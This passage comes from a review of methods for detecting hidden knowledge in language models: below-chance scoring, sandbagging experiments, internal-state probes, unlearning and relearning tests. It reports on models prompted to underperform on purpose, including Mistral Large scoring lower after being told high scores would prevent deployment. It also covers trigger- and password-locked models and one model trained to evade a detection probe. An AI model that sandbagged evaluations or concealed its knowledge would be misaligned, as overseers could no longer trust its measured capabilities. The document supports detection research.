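where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i answers are right. If every answer is wrong, this reduces to (1 − 1/k)^n. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

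| Options | Wrong answers in a row for p < 0.05 | Wrong answers in a row for p < 0.001 | Highest score out of 100 with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 41 |
| 4 | 11 | 25 | 17 |
| 10 | 29 | 66 | 4 |

Adding wrong options makes each wrong answer weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because a guesser would usually be wrong anyway. Tsuji instead suggests offering three sets of coins, two of which count as correct. A guesser then fails only a third of the time, so three wrong answers in a row are enough for p < 0.05. The same design would work for a language model.

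The test assumes that the answers are independent, so asking a model the same question 11 times doesn't count as asking 11 questions. Anyone who runs many tests also needs a stricter threshold, since 12 tests of models that only guess would produce at least one result with p < 0.05 about 46% of the time.

### Small models told to underperform

In April 2026, Cacioli tested whether language models told to do badly would reveal what they knew, as Tsuji's suspect did. Cacioli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, once under each of four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 answers in total.

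One instruction told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama-3-8B in law, but a score would have had to be about 6% or lower to be significantly below chance.

Qwen-2.5-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini mostly did not follow the instruction and gave their normal answer on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it, and its economics score fell from 49% to 30%, but it did this mostly through its tendency to choose E and F. E alone made up 31.8% of its answers.

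Asking instead for the option least likely to be correct lowered Qwen's scores to between 2.4% and 12%, and Phi's to between 3% and 8.4%. Llama's scores stayed above 10% in every subject. Cacioli concludes that Qwen and Phi can avoid the right answer but don't interpret "deliberately underperform" as an instruction to do so. A model can follow the instruction to underperform just by answering carelessly.

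Cacioli also writes that the scores below chance would survive a correction for multiple tests, but only about half of them would. Each score comes from about 167 questions. A guesser would get 2.4% or less about once in 7,000 attempts, but 8.4% or less about 29% of the time. Averaged over the four subjects, though, Qwen scored about 6% and Phi about 5%, both clearly below chance.

### Avoiding an answer or favoring a position

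Suppose a model picks each letter i with probability r_i whatever the question is, and letter i is correct in a fraction c_i of the questions. Its expected score is

Σ r_i·c_i.

If the tester shuffles the options so that every letter is equally likely to be correct, each c_i is 1/k. The r_i add up to 1, so the expected score is 1/k, and even a strong preference for certain letters can't push it below chance. Without shuffling, a model that always answers A scores only 2% if A is correct in 2% of the questions.

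The first study kept the options in their original order, so Llama might have favored E and F because of the options the benchmark's developers had put there. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) gave the models the same 2,000 questions in the original order and with the options rotated by one to nine places. Llama favored E more strongly than in the first study, and rotation hardly changed this. It chose E for 51.2% of its answers in the original order and 49.9% after rotation.

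With rotated options, Llama was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. If the correct answer had always been at A, a tester would have seen a score far below chance and could easily have mistaken it for avoidance.

Position doesn't explain all of Llama's answers, however. It chose E about half the time overall but 72% of the time when E was correct, so correctness still influenced its choice. The preregistered test was also inconclusive. Cacioli had required Llama to keep the same letter after rotation on more than half of the questions, but it did so on 37.3%. On 19.7%, it chose the same answer as before under its new letter. On the rest it did neither, often switching among E, F and G.

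Rotating the answer options is a limited control because it keeps neighboring options together and can't separate a preference for the letter E from a preference for fifth place. A full shuffle would help with the first problem, and different labels would help with the second.

### More precise instructions

Asking for the least likely answer had worked on two models, so a more precise instruction might also work on Llama. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) compared six instructions on two Llama models with 8 billion weights each, using the same ten-option questions. The table shows each model's score and how often it chose its most common letter.

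| Instruction | Llama-3-8B: score | Most common letter | Llama-3.1-8B: score | Most common letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 38.4% | 14% | 40.8% | 15% |
| Vague hostile instruction | 29.9% | 23% | 32.6% | 25% |
| Underperform | 21.7% | 50% | 22.3% | 64% |
| Imitate a weaker model | 14.2% | 53% | 18.5% | 72% |
| Invert the answer | 13.5% | 33% | 18.2% | 29% |
| Identify the likely answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | 99.9% | 12.8% | 87% |
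| Choose the least likely answer | 16.9% | 36% | 18.4% | 57% |

None of these scores is significantly below chance. When told to identify the likely answer and then avoid it, as Ben does, both models chose option I nearly every time. They also chose I every time the prompt specified the answer format but contained no question. Someone who saw only Llama-3-8B's score of 9.9% might think the model knew nothing about these subjects.

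Cacioli suggests that two steps may be too much for models this small. Other explanations are possible, and the study tested only one two-step instruction. Letting the models reason before answering might change the result.

Under the other five instructions, the models still did better on questions they normally got right. Cacioli takes this as evidence that they were responding to the content of the questions. That seems fair, but the result isn't evidence of avoidance, which would make a model do worse on the questions it normally got right.

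### Larger models

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, told models with up to 27 billion weights to pick the most incorrect answer. The largest, Qwen3.5-27B, scored below chance on OpenBookQA, an easy science test with four options, where it got 8% right instead of its normal 95% or so. It did not score below chance on GPQA, a graduate-level test with four options, where it got 29% right, or on the ten-option test that Cacioli used, where it got 17% right.

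A below-chance score is evidence of hidden knowledge because a model can't reliably avoid an answer it doesn't know. If a model knows a share q of the answers and guesses the rest from k options, its normal score is q + (1 − q)/k. If it avoids every answer it knows, its score is (1 − q)/k. Qwen's best GPQA score with ordinary prompts was 41%, which makes q about 21%, so perfect avoidance would lower its score only to about 20%. On a test of 100 questions, that wouldn't be significantly below the 25% expected by chance. On OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives a score of about 2% with perfect avoidance. Below-chance scores are therefore most useful on questions the model would find easy.

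The formula is only a rough guide. It gives 5% for Qwen-2.5-7B in economics, but the model scored 2.4% when Cacioli asked for the least likely answer. Even when a model can't identify the right option, it may be able to identify some wrong ones and pick one of those.

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) told Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion weights, to answer incorrectly. They report that random changes to its weights multiplied its score on school science questions by 10.3. Since no score can exceed 100%, the original score must have been below 10%, well under the 25% or so expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-70B's scores rose by factors of 1.6 to 2.7, which is too little to show whether they started below chance.

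Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the largest current models. These models follow instructions better, so they may be more able to avoid answers based on their content, but also to keep their scores at chance.

### Low scores without avoidance

A prompt can create a position bias without mentioning the questions. Batorski and colleagues searched for prompts about coming first that didn't tell the model which option to choose. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A at least about 99% of the time on all three tests. Unlearning can also create a position bias, as in the models that kept choosing the last option whether its text was "I don't know" or something about the weather.

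Scores can also be low because the model answers in the wrong format. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had unlearned WMDP's four-option biology questions. After unlearning with a method called RMU, only 40% of the model's replies were a single letter from A to D, and about 40% of those were correct. If every other reply counted as wrong, the score would be 0.4 × 0.4, or about 16%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it would look like avoidance of the correct answer. Jang and colleagues instead scored the other replies at 25%, which brought the total to about 30%.

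The researchers also ignored the written reply and took whichever of the four letters had the highest logit as the model's answer. Across the models, this accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy on the written answers, so they conclude that the models generally weren't hiding knowledge through their answer format. A tester with access to the logits can use this method to check whether a below-chance score comes from unreadable replies.

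Another artifact affects classifiers, such as those trained to detect a secret in a model's replies. Researchers with little data often use *cross-validation*. In one version, they set aside one example, train the classifier on the rest, test it on that example, and repeat this for each example. Suppose there are five replies from a model with a secret and five from a model without one, and the replies contain no useful signal. The classifier may just predict whichever group is more common in its training data. Setting aside a reply from the model with the secret leaves four replies from that model and five from the other, so the classifier predicts the wrong group. The same happens in reverse for the other model, so the classifier scores 0%.

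Ten wrong answers out of ten would normally give p < 0.001, but these predictions aren't independent, because each reply that the researchers set aside changes the balance of the training data. They can check whether this explains the low score by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure. If the score with shuffled labels is still close to 0%, the original score is not evidence of a signal. Testing the classifier on a separate set of examples avoids the problem.

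Finally, an honest score can fall below chance if many of the questions have a tempting wrong answer. Somebody who doesn't know the capital of Australia may well choose Sydney over Canberra. Shuffling the options doesn't help, because Sydney is just as tempting in any position. A below-chance score on shuffled options shows that the model's answers depend on which option is correct, but that dependence could come from a misconception. The tester can rule this out by giving the model the same questions with a normal instruction. Qwen-2.5-7B normally did well in economics, so misconceptions can't explain its 2.4% score.

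### Scores at chance

Ben could have escaped detection by getting half the answers right. Orthey and colleagues report that 45% to 50% of people told to fake an impairment try something like this, while about 40% choose wrong answers.

Orthey and colleagues looked for traces of this strategy in 73 people who pretended to be red-green color-blind. In each of 100 trials, the participants had to pick the green square from a red and a green one, and all of them deliberately mixed right and wrong answers. In the standard version of the test, the number of correct answers didn't distinguish them from simulated guessers (AUC 0.53). The number of times they switched between right and wrong answers distinguished them better (AUC 0.69), because people who try to look random switch too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%.

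This probably wouldn't work on most language models. Benchmarks usually put each question in a separate conversation, so the model has no information about whether its last answer was right and can't alternate.

Comparing scores on easy and hard questions may be more useful. Orthey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which fakers scored below chance on easy questions and closer to chance on hard ones, while honest people did best on the easy ones. An overall score at chance could therefore hide a below-chance score on the easy questions. To avoid detection this way, a model would have to mix right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty.

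A model can also underperform while still scoring well above chance, and a test for below-chance scores would miss this. Tice and colleagues gave Mistral Large a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well on a math test. The model then solved only 20 of 30 school problems, though some versions with randomly altered weights solved all 30.

A low score can also depend on the prompt. Jang and colleagues tested a model after applying an unlearning method called ELM. It scored around 30% on biology questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When they put unrelated Hindi text before each question, the score rose to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model.

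Clinicians have a partial solution that doesn't carry over to unlearning. Slick added a "questionable" category for scores around chance, which caught many more fakers without flagging any honest test-takers. This works because even people with severe brain injuries usually do better than chance on such easy tests. But a model that has really forgotten a subject should score around chance on it, so such a score isn't suspicious.

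## Reading suppressed answers from internal states

A probe may find the right answers in a model's internal states even when the model scores at chance. Three papers from 2026 report tests for suppressed knowledge in these states, and two of them reach conflicting conclusions about whether common unlearning methods remove it.

### How an output layer can ignore an answer

In its last step, a model multiplies its final internal state R by a matrix W and adds a fixed list of numbers b. This gives the logits, V = WR + b, which softmax turns into probabilities for the next token, Z. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities (67%, 24% and 9%) as 7, 6 and 5.

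Suppose that moving the state one step along a direction v adds 5 to every logit. If the state is at +1 along v when the correct answer is yes and at −1 when the correct answer is no, the output probabilities are the same in both cases. A probe that reads the position along v would still identify the correct answer every time.

Reisizadeh and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Let S be the correct answer and μ_S the average position along v of the states that go with it. Individual states scatter around μ_S with variance τ². The output layer is *ε-insensitive* to v if one step along v changes all the logits by the same amount, give or take ε. If the scatter along v is normally distributed, and the rest of the state's variation is also unrelated to the question and the answer, then

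I(S; R) ≥ ½·log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε²·Var(μ_S).

Here C is the text the model has read so far, and N is the *entropy power*, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution. If μ_S is normally distributed with a variance of 1, τ² is 0.01 and ε is 0.01, the state reveals at least 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) about the answer, while the output reveals at most 0.0001 nats.

The first bound comes from using only the position along v, which is μ_S plus noise. The second comes from comparing two answers with average positions μ and μ′. Apart from the shared amount that softmax ignores, their logits differ by at most ε·|μ − μ′|. The KL divergence between their output distributions is therefore at most ε²·|μ − μ′|²/2, and averaging this over all pairs of answers gives ε²·Var(μ_S).

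The first bound depends on the layers that produce the state, and the second depends on the output layer. Training could therefore reduce the output's leakage to zero without changing the state.

The simple yes/no example supports this conclusion better than the theorem does. The second bound conditions on the question, and a factual question already determines its correct answer, so I(S; Z | C) is zero for every model, including one that always answers correctly. The first bound guarantees nothing when there are only a few possible answers, such as four, because N(μ_S) is then zero. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* avoids the second bound's problem by measuring *usable information*, meaning how well a limited reader, such as a linear probe, can predict the answer from the state.

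### Generative probes

To test whether real unlearned models still encode suppressed answers this way, Reisizadeh and colleagues attached a new output layer, which they call a generative probe, to each layer. They started each probe as a copy of the model's output layer and trained it on 80% of the forget set's questions to produce the correct answers from that layer's internal states. Training ran for at most 50 passes and ended early if three passes brought no improvement. Each probe then answered the other 20% of the questions.

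| Benchmark | Model | Material to forget | Unlearning methods | Score for the probe's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B | 400 questions about 20 invented authors | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Share of answers that imply the correct one |
| MUSE-News | Llama-2-7B | 100 articles and 100 questions | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Word overlap |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr-7B | Correct options rewritten as open answers | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Rating from 1 to 4 by a language model |

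GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. SURE and SAM are meant to make unlearning harder to reverse. RMU (*representation misdirection for unlearning*) pushes the internal states for texts in the forget set toward a single random vector at one chosen layer, and keeps the states for other texts close to their original values.

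On TOFU, the models' outputs implied the correct answer 18.6% of the time after NPO, 17.4% after RMU and 15.6% after SimNPO. For almost all methods, probes on some layers recovered the correct answer more often than the outputs implied it.

The gap between the models' outputs and what probes recovered was widest for news articles. Asked to continue an article, the original model scored 56.3 for overlap with the true text. The score fell to 22.5 after unlearning with GradDiff, 13.9 with SimNPO, 0.3 with NPO and 0.0 with SURE and SAM. For every method, the probes still recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers. On questions about the news, probes on the last few layers also beat the outputs of all five unlearned models.

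On WMDP, the outputs after GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO received the lowest possible ratings or nearly so, but the probes still produced substantial hazardous content. RMU leaked more than NPO and SimNPO, although it had looked best on the usual multiple-choice test, where lower scores are better and it scored 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO and 41.6% for SimNPO.

The theorem may not describe what happened in these models. It concerns the final internal state, but in the paper's main example, the probes recovered the year 2005 from layer 28, three layers earlier. The layers in between may have removed the answer, in which case it never reached the output layer.

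### Passing a linear probe and failing a generative one

RMU had also done well against linear probes. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) describes a typical probe for WMDP. A linear classifier learns from half of the questions which of the four options is correct, and then predicts the answers to the other half. If the classifier gets about 25% right, the unlearning counts as successful.

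To defeat a four-way linear probe, a method only has to disturb the information that separates four options at one position in the text. A generative probe reads the states at every token of the answer and can output any token in the vocabulary. On Zephyr-7B, whose states have 4,096 numbers and whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, a generative probe has about 131 million weights, while a four-way linear probe has about 16,000. Both are linear up to the final softmax, so the generative probe's advantage comes from how much it reads and how much it can learn.

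Linear probes can be enough to recover answers suppressed by other unlearning methods. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined a model whose developers had trained it on Harry Potter texts with the distinctive names and terms replaced by generic ones. GPT-4's ratings of the model's familiarity with the books were 77% lower than its ratings for the original model. But on easy two-option trivia questions, linear probes found the right answer in the model's internal states as often as in the original's.

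A generative probe is more powerful, but its results are also harder to interpret because it may learn some of the answers itself. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe splitting the data by question rather than by author. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so if the split was random, the probe would have trained on about 16 of them before being tested on the other four. It could learn an author's genre or home country from the training questions and use it to answer the test questions.

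Training 131 million weights on most of the forget set also resembles a relearning test that changes only the output layer. Success would then partly reflect what the model still contains and partly how quickly it can relearn. The test sets are also small, with only 20 questions for the news.

### The Probe of Internal Recognition

Dingeto used a much simpler reader. The *Probe of Internal Recognition* (PIR) adapts the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. A guilty suspect should react more strongly to the detail they recognize. PIR works in four steps:

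1. Give the model a question with its options, and record the internal state at the last token of each option.
2. Do this for questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each, subtract the average state of the wrong options from the state of the correct one. The average of these differences is the *recognition direction*, w.
3. For a new question, take the dot product of each option's state with w. The option with the highest score is the one the model recognizes.
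4. Subtract the score of the option the model chose from the highest score. A large difference suggests that the model recognized one answer and gave another.

Suppose options A to D score 0.2, 1.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and the model recognizes B. If it answers C, the difference between B's score and the score of its answer is 1.3. If it answers B, the difference is zero.

PIR needs little training data. In Google's Gemma-2-9b, ten known questions were enough to find the hidden answer 82% of the time. A question counted as known only if the model answered it correctly in every rotation of the options, which random guessing would achieve on only 0.4% of four-option questions. Dingeto kept the questions used to find w separate from those used for testing.

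The table shows how often PIR picked out the correct answer in versions of Gemma-2-9b. On questions whose answers the model had never learned, PIR was right about 30% to 35% of the time.

| Version of the model | Correct answer recognized |
|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | 85% |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 63% |
| Trained by others to answer wrongly without a password | 93% |
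| Treated by others with circuit breaking, which disrupts the states behind harmful replies | 90% |
| After unlearning with RMU | 39% |

According to the paper's summary, recognition stayed between 85% and 93% for every form of concealment, but it was outside that range for the model that imitated a weaker one. It was also outside that range for some of the models that Dingeto only instructed to lie, where it ranged from 70% to 87%.

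RMU lowered recognition from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known. A stricter analysis, which chose the layer without using the test questions, gave 30%, against 34% for the never-known questions. Shuffling the labels produced similar scores often enough that the result could be chance (p = 0.086). The probe scored 75% on a check that it still worked.

When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity knowledge, recognition of biology answers also fell, from 91% to 68%, and recognition of chemistry answers fell from 76% to 51%. Some of the drop in recognition of cybersecurity answers may therefore come from general damage to the model.

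### Recognizing an answer and preparing to give one

A probe trained on lies can succeed just by reading the model's output and reversing it. On two-option questions, one such probe was right 98.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on lies, because the correct answer was no longer the opposite of the output in the training data. PIR passed this test.

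Models may store what they know separately from what they will say. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model knew that a math problem was solvable and whether it would say so. The probes used different directions in the internal states, and what the model would say was easier to read. A careless probe could easily detect what the model would say instead of what it knows.

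A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, so Dingeto also changed the states. Adding the recognition direction w at the tokens of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction that favors the option's letter in the output had no effect. Microsoft's phi-4 chose the altered option 12.2% of the time. The recognition direction therefore influences the answer, but most answers didn't move to the altered option. Dingeto also couldn't show that the model needs it.

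PIR also provides information that the output probabilities don't. Dingeto compared how well PIR and a detector that used only those probabilities could separate concealed answers from unknown ones. In the password-locked model, the AUC was 0.89 for PIR and 0.85 for the output detector. In the circuit-broken model, it was 0.85 for PIR and 0.86 for the output detector. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.93 in the password-locked model and 0.90 in the circuit-broken one. In another test, the output detector's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model gave its wrong answers more confidently, while PIR's stayed near 0.95.

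For open questions, Dingeto collected candidate answers by sampling the model several times. In a model trained to suppress correct answers, PIR found the correct candidate 74% of the time. But a method that used only the candidates' text did so 68% of the time, so the internal states added little.

### A model trained to evade the probe

Dingeto then trained a version of Gemma to answer correctly after a trigger and wrongly without it, with an added penalty whenever PIR could recognize the correct answer without the trigger. With the trigger, the model still answered 71% of the questions correctly. Without it, PIR recognized the correct answer only 34% of the time, close to the 31% for unknown questions. A stronger linear probe, a probe found without labels and a nonlinear probe did no better.

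The model's answers revealed its hidden knowledge instead. Without the trigger, it got only 11% of four-option questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been using the correct answers somewhere in its computation. A model also trained to score at chance could have passed both tests.

Testing a probe on the same questions used to fit it would have hidden this failure. Dingeto first reported that a fixed version of PIR still recognized 68% of the evading model's answers, but withdrew the claim when the figure fell to 37% on separate test questions.

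### Activation fragmentation

Peleg and colleagues test whether a model's states respond consistently to a subject it has learned, rather than looking for a particular answer. For each question and answer about Harry Potter, they made a copy with other names, such as Alex Ryden for Harry Potter and Crystal Academy for Hogwarts. Subtracting the state for the copy from the state for the original should cancel what the two texts have in common.

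They divided these differences into ten batches, averaged each batch and scaled the averages to length 1. *Fragmentation* is the mean squared distance between the ten resulting directions, or

2 − 2 × (average cosine similarity).

It is 0 if the directions are identical and 2 if they are unrelated. Peleg and colleagues expected low values for subjects the model knows.

Fragmentation was lower for 96 questions about Harry Potter than for 100 about TOFU's invented authors in all ten models. The gap was large for Llama-3-8B (0.42 against 1.27) but small for Qwen2.5-14B (1.12 against 1.15). Gemma-7B scored 0.89 on the invented authors, which is lower than Qwen2.5-14B's score on Harry Potter, so no single cutoff would work for every model.

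The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the average gap ranged from 0.7 to 18.9 times the typical spread between models, depending on the analysis. The largest figure came from choosing the layer where the known and unknown subjects differed most.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the differences would be more consistent for Harry Potter even if the model knew nothing about either subject. The Harry Potter questions are all about one fictional world and repeatedly change the same few names. The 100 TOFU questions were sampled at random from 4,000 about 200 authors, so they probably covered about 80 people, each with a different replacement name. A fairer test would use many questions about one invented world.

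### Fragmentation and later recovery

Peleg and colleagues also asked whether fragmentation after unlearning predicts how much knowledge an attacker can recover. They applied five methods to three models and three subjects, then attacked 44 or 45 of the resulting models.

Models with higher fragmentation recovered less when the prompt included five example questions with answers (rank correlation −0.51). Fragmentation was unrelated to recovery under two other attacks, one that adds an optimized string to the prompt and one that changes the internal states, but two related measures of spread correlated positively with it (+0.45 and +0.48). No measure predicted membership inference. Peleg and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that example questions rely on one coherent direction, while the other two attacks work better when there are more directions to exploit.

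Some of the attack scores are poor measures of knowledge. The attack with an optimized string used five questions on each of the three subjects. It never succeeded against the three untouched models, which still had all their knowledge, but it succeeded on every question for many of the unlearned models. Adding examples to the prompt usually changed accuracy by no more than three questions out of 25.

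Low fragmentation can also result from damage to the model. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, Qwen2.5-7B's answers had no word overlap with the correct ones, yet its fragmentation fell from 0.53 to 0.28, which by this measure indicates more knowledge of the subject than before. A model that produces much the same state for every question would give this result.

The paper says that RMU changes fragmentation more noticeably than methods that act on outputs do. But in the two Llama models, RMU changed fragmentation by less than 0.01 for all three subjects. Word overlap with the correct answers hardly changed in those runs either. RMU had barely affected the models, so the results are weak evidence of what it does when it works.

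### Why two probes disagree about RMU

Dingeto's probe found almost no trace of the answers after RMU, while Reisizadeh and colleagues' probes found a lot. The papers also disagree about NPO. In Qwen2.5-7B, PIR's recognition of biology answers fell from 85% to 36% after RMU and to 38% after NPO, compared with 35% for unknown questions.

The disagreement is smaller for Zephyr-7B, which both papers tested after unlearning on WMDP biology. PIR fell from 91% to only 46% after RMU and 51% after NPO, still above the 28% to 40% it scored on unknown questions in Dingeto's main test of eight models. So both probes probably detected some remaining information in Zephyr.

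The papers define erasure differently. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay the same. Reisizadeh and colleagues also require that nobody can recover it from the model's internal states. A model could meet the first standard and fail the second if its states still held the answer in a form that its later layers couldn't use.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, propose a third standard, under which the final internal states for the forget set must be statistically independent of the next token. They prove that

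(share of tokens predicted correctly) − (share expected from guessing) ≤ C·√HSIC.

HSIC measures dependence, including nonlinear dependence, and is zero only under independence. C is larger when the model's predictions change abruptly between similar states.

By this standard, RMU would succeed completely if it moved every state to the same point. Suppose a model should forget that an author's father was a florist and her mother a game developer. If the questions about the father's and mother's occupations led to the same state, the model would have to give the same answer to both, and no probe could tell them apart. Shkabrii and colleagues' own method removes only the dependence, so the model can still name two different, wrong occupations.

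In practice, RMU only brings the states closer together. If one answer's states are at 100.01 along some direction and another's are at 99.99, they look nearly identical, but a trained classifier can separate them perfectly if the noise is smaller than the gap. A large decoder trained on hundreds of answers may find such differences when PIR's single averaged direction misses them.

A model can be independent of the text and still predict some of it, as even a retrained reference model can. Shkabrii and colleagues therefore take their targets from retrained models on several benchmarks. Their standard applies only to the final layer, so a probe on an earlier layer might still recover the text.

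RMU does better when judged by the model's outputs. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) measured how short a prompt could be and still make Zephyr-7B produce a given text about hazardous biology. The median text was 2.5 times as long as its prompt for the original model, 1.58 times after NPO and 1.25 times after RMU, so RMU made extraction hardest. This doesn't contradict the generative probes, which read the model's internal states before its later layers have processed them.

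Knowledge can also be missing from the states and still present in the weights. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) read an RMU model's internal states through the model's output layer, and the resulting answers to cybersecurity questions were no more accurate than the model's normal ones. Yet altering the model restored most of its score on biology. PIR may therefore be right that the answers are hard to find in the states after RMU, even if the model hasn't lost them.

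### Controls for a probe

Dingeto's result has better controls than the generative probes'.

| Control | What it helps rule out | PIR | Generative probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model never learned | Guessing from plausibility or style | Yes | No |
| Shuffled labels | A good score by luck, or from choosing the best layer | Yes | No |
| Text without internal states | Answers that the wording gives away | Yes | No |
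| The model before unlearning | A probe too weak to find anything | Yes | Yes |
| Retrained reference | Answers inferred from other training data | No | No |

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe learns by itself. They give each input a random label, train the same kind of probe on these labels and calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels.

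A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 85% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points. Barez and colleagues note that low selectivity makes it impossible to tell whether the probe detected the property or relied on something else.

But low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) assigned a random part of speech to each distinct word, and its probe learned these labels with 74% accuracy, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. The paper's other tests suggested that this probe learned less by itself than the other probes it was compared with. Internal states contain the identity of each word, which may be enough to learn a random label for it.

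Shuffling can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether a probe was detecting only a state's position in the chain of reasoning. It shuffled the labels among states at the same position, so a probe that used only position would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. For TOFU, researchers could shuffle the answers among questions about the same author. A probe that had learned only the author's general profile would do almost as well on the shuffled answers, while one that read individual facts would do much worse.

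The model's own logits are another useful comparison. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a model with 0.6 billion weights answered yes to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion was valid, half of which should have been no. The gap between its logits for yes and no was larger for valid conclusions but always favored yes. Moving the cutoff raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, without any access to its internal states. The paper distinguishes three reasons for uninformative answers:

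| Logit gap | Probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | Informative | The cutoff is in the wrong place |
| Uninformative | Informative | The output doesn't use what the states contain |
| Uninformative | Uninformative | The probe finds no further knowledge |

The paper tested the last case with mazes too long for the model to follow. The AUC was 0.54 for the logit gap and 0.58 for the probe, both close to the chance level of 0.5, so the probe didn't falsely detect hidden knowledge. For a model trained to avoid answers, an AUC far below 0.5 would also be informative.

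When models wrote their own answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible text did at least as well as the probes. Researchers should therefore compare a generative probe's score with what a reader could get from the question and the style of the other answers.

The most direct control is to fit the same probes to a model retrained without the forget set. For the TOFU experiment, this would have meant training a 1-billion-parameter model on the other 3,600 questions. If the probes had scored as well on that model as on the unlearned ones, the apparent leak would have come from the probes. Retraining is impractical for WMDP, so the best available baseline is a set of similar questions whose answers the model never learned.

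## Testing for knowledge by changing the weights

Probes read a model's internal states without changing its weights, so they can miss knowledge that is stored in the weights but doesn't show up in those states. A relearning test trains the model on the removed answers, which can bring such knowledge back but could also teach the answers to a model that never knew them.

One solution is to train on some of the removed facts and test on others. Suppose a teacher goes through the first 15 questions of the true/false test with Ana and Ben, then asks them to redo the last five. Ana still has to guess, because the first 15 answers don't help with the last five. If Ben stops avoiding the right answers and gets all five right, he probably knew them already, since a guesser would do so only about once in 32 attempts.

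### Held-out facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this idea. By their definition, unlearning removes a fact only if a different fact would have led to the same finished weights, apart from the randomness of training. For example, nothing about the weights should depend on whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If θ stands for the weights before unlearning, U for the unlearning method and Y for the correct answer, the condition is

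I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they estimated it. They divided each set of facts into five groups of 157 questions and applied unlearning to all five. They then retrained the model on four groups, called T, and tested it on the fifth, called V. They chose facts that don't help in guessing the others, such as the years of major 20th-century events. The unlearning used plain text and the retraining used multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove the fact itself, not just the model's ability to answer in one format.

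They tested gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Their main measure was

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining).

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning left the model's other abilities mostly intact. This includes RMU, for which the two probes in the previous section gave conflicting results.

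The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge the model recovers, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 64% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 56%, but a model that only guessed would score 25%, which is already a recovery rate of 39%. If we count only the points above chance, the unlearned model has recovered about 80% of the knowledge.

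Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned models on random birth years for invented people and then tried to remove this knowledge. A model that had never seen these birth years scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above chance, so the facts in T contained little or no information about those in V. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing alone would give a rate of at least 25%, so these two methods may have removed nearly all of the knowledge. The recovery rate after RMU was still high.

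Some researchers suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, which makes it easy to remove. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which first teach a model invented facts, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for ordinary knowledge.

In a further experiment, they made sure that the information stayed in the model. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the layers, then froze that half and unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the birthdays they meant to keep was 82%. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%.

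### Later unlearning methods

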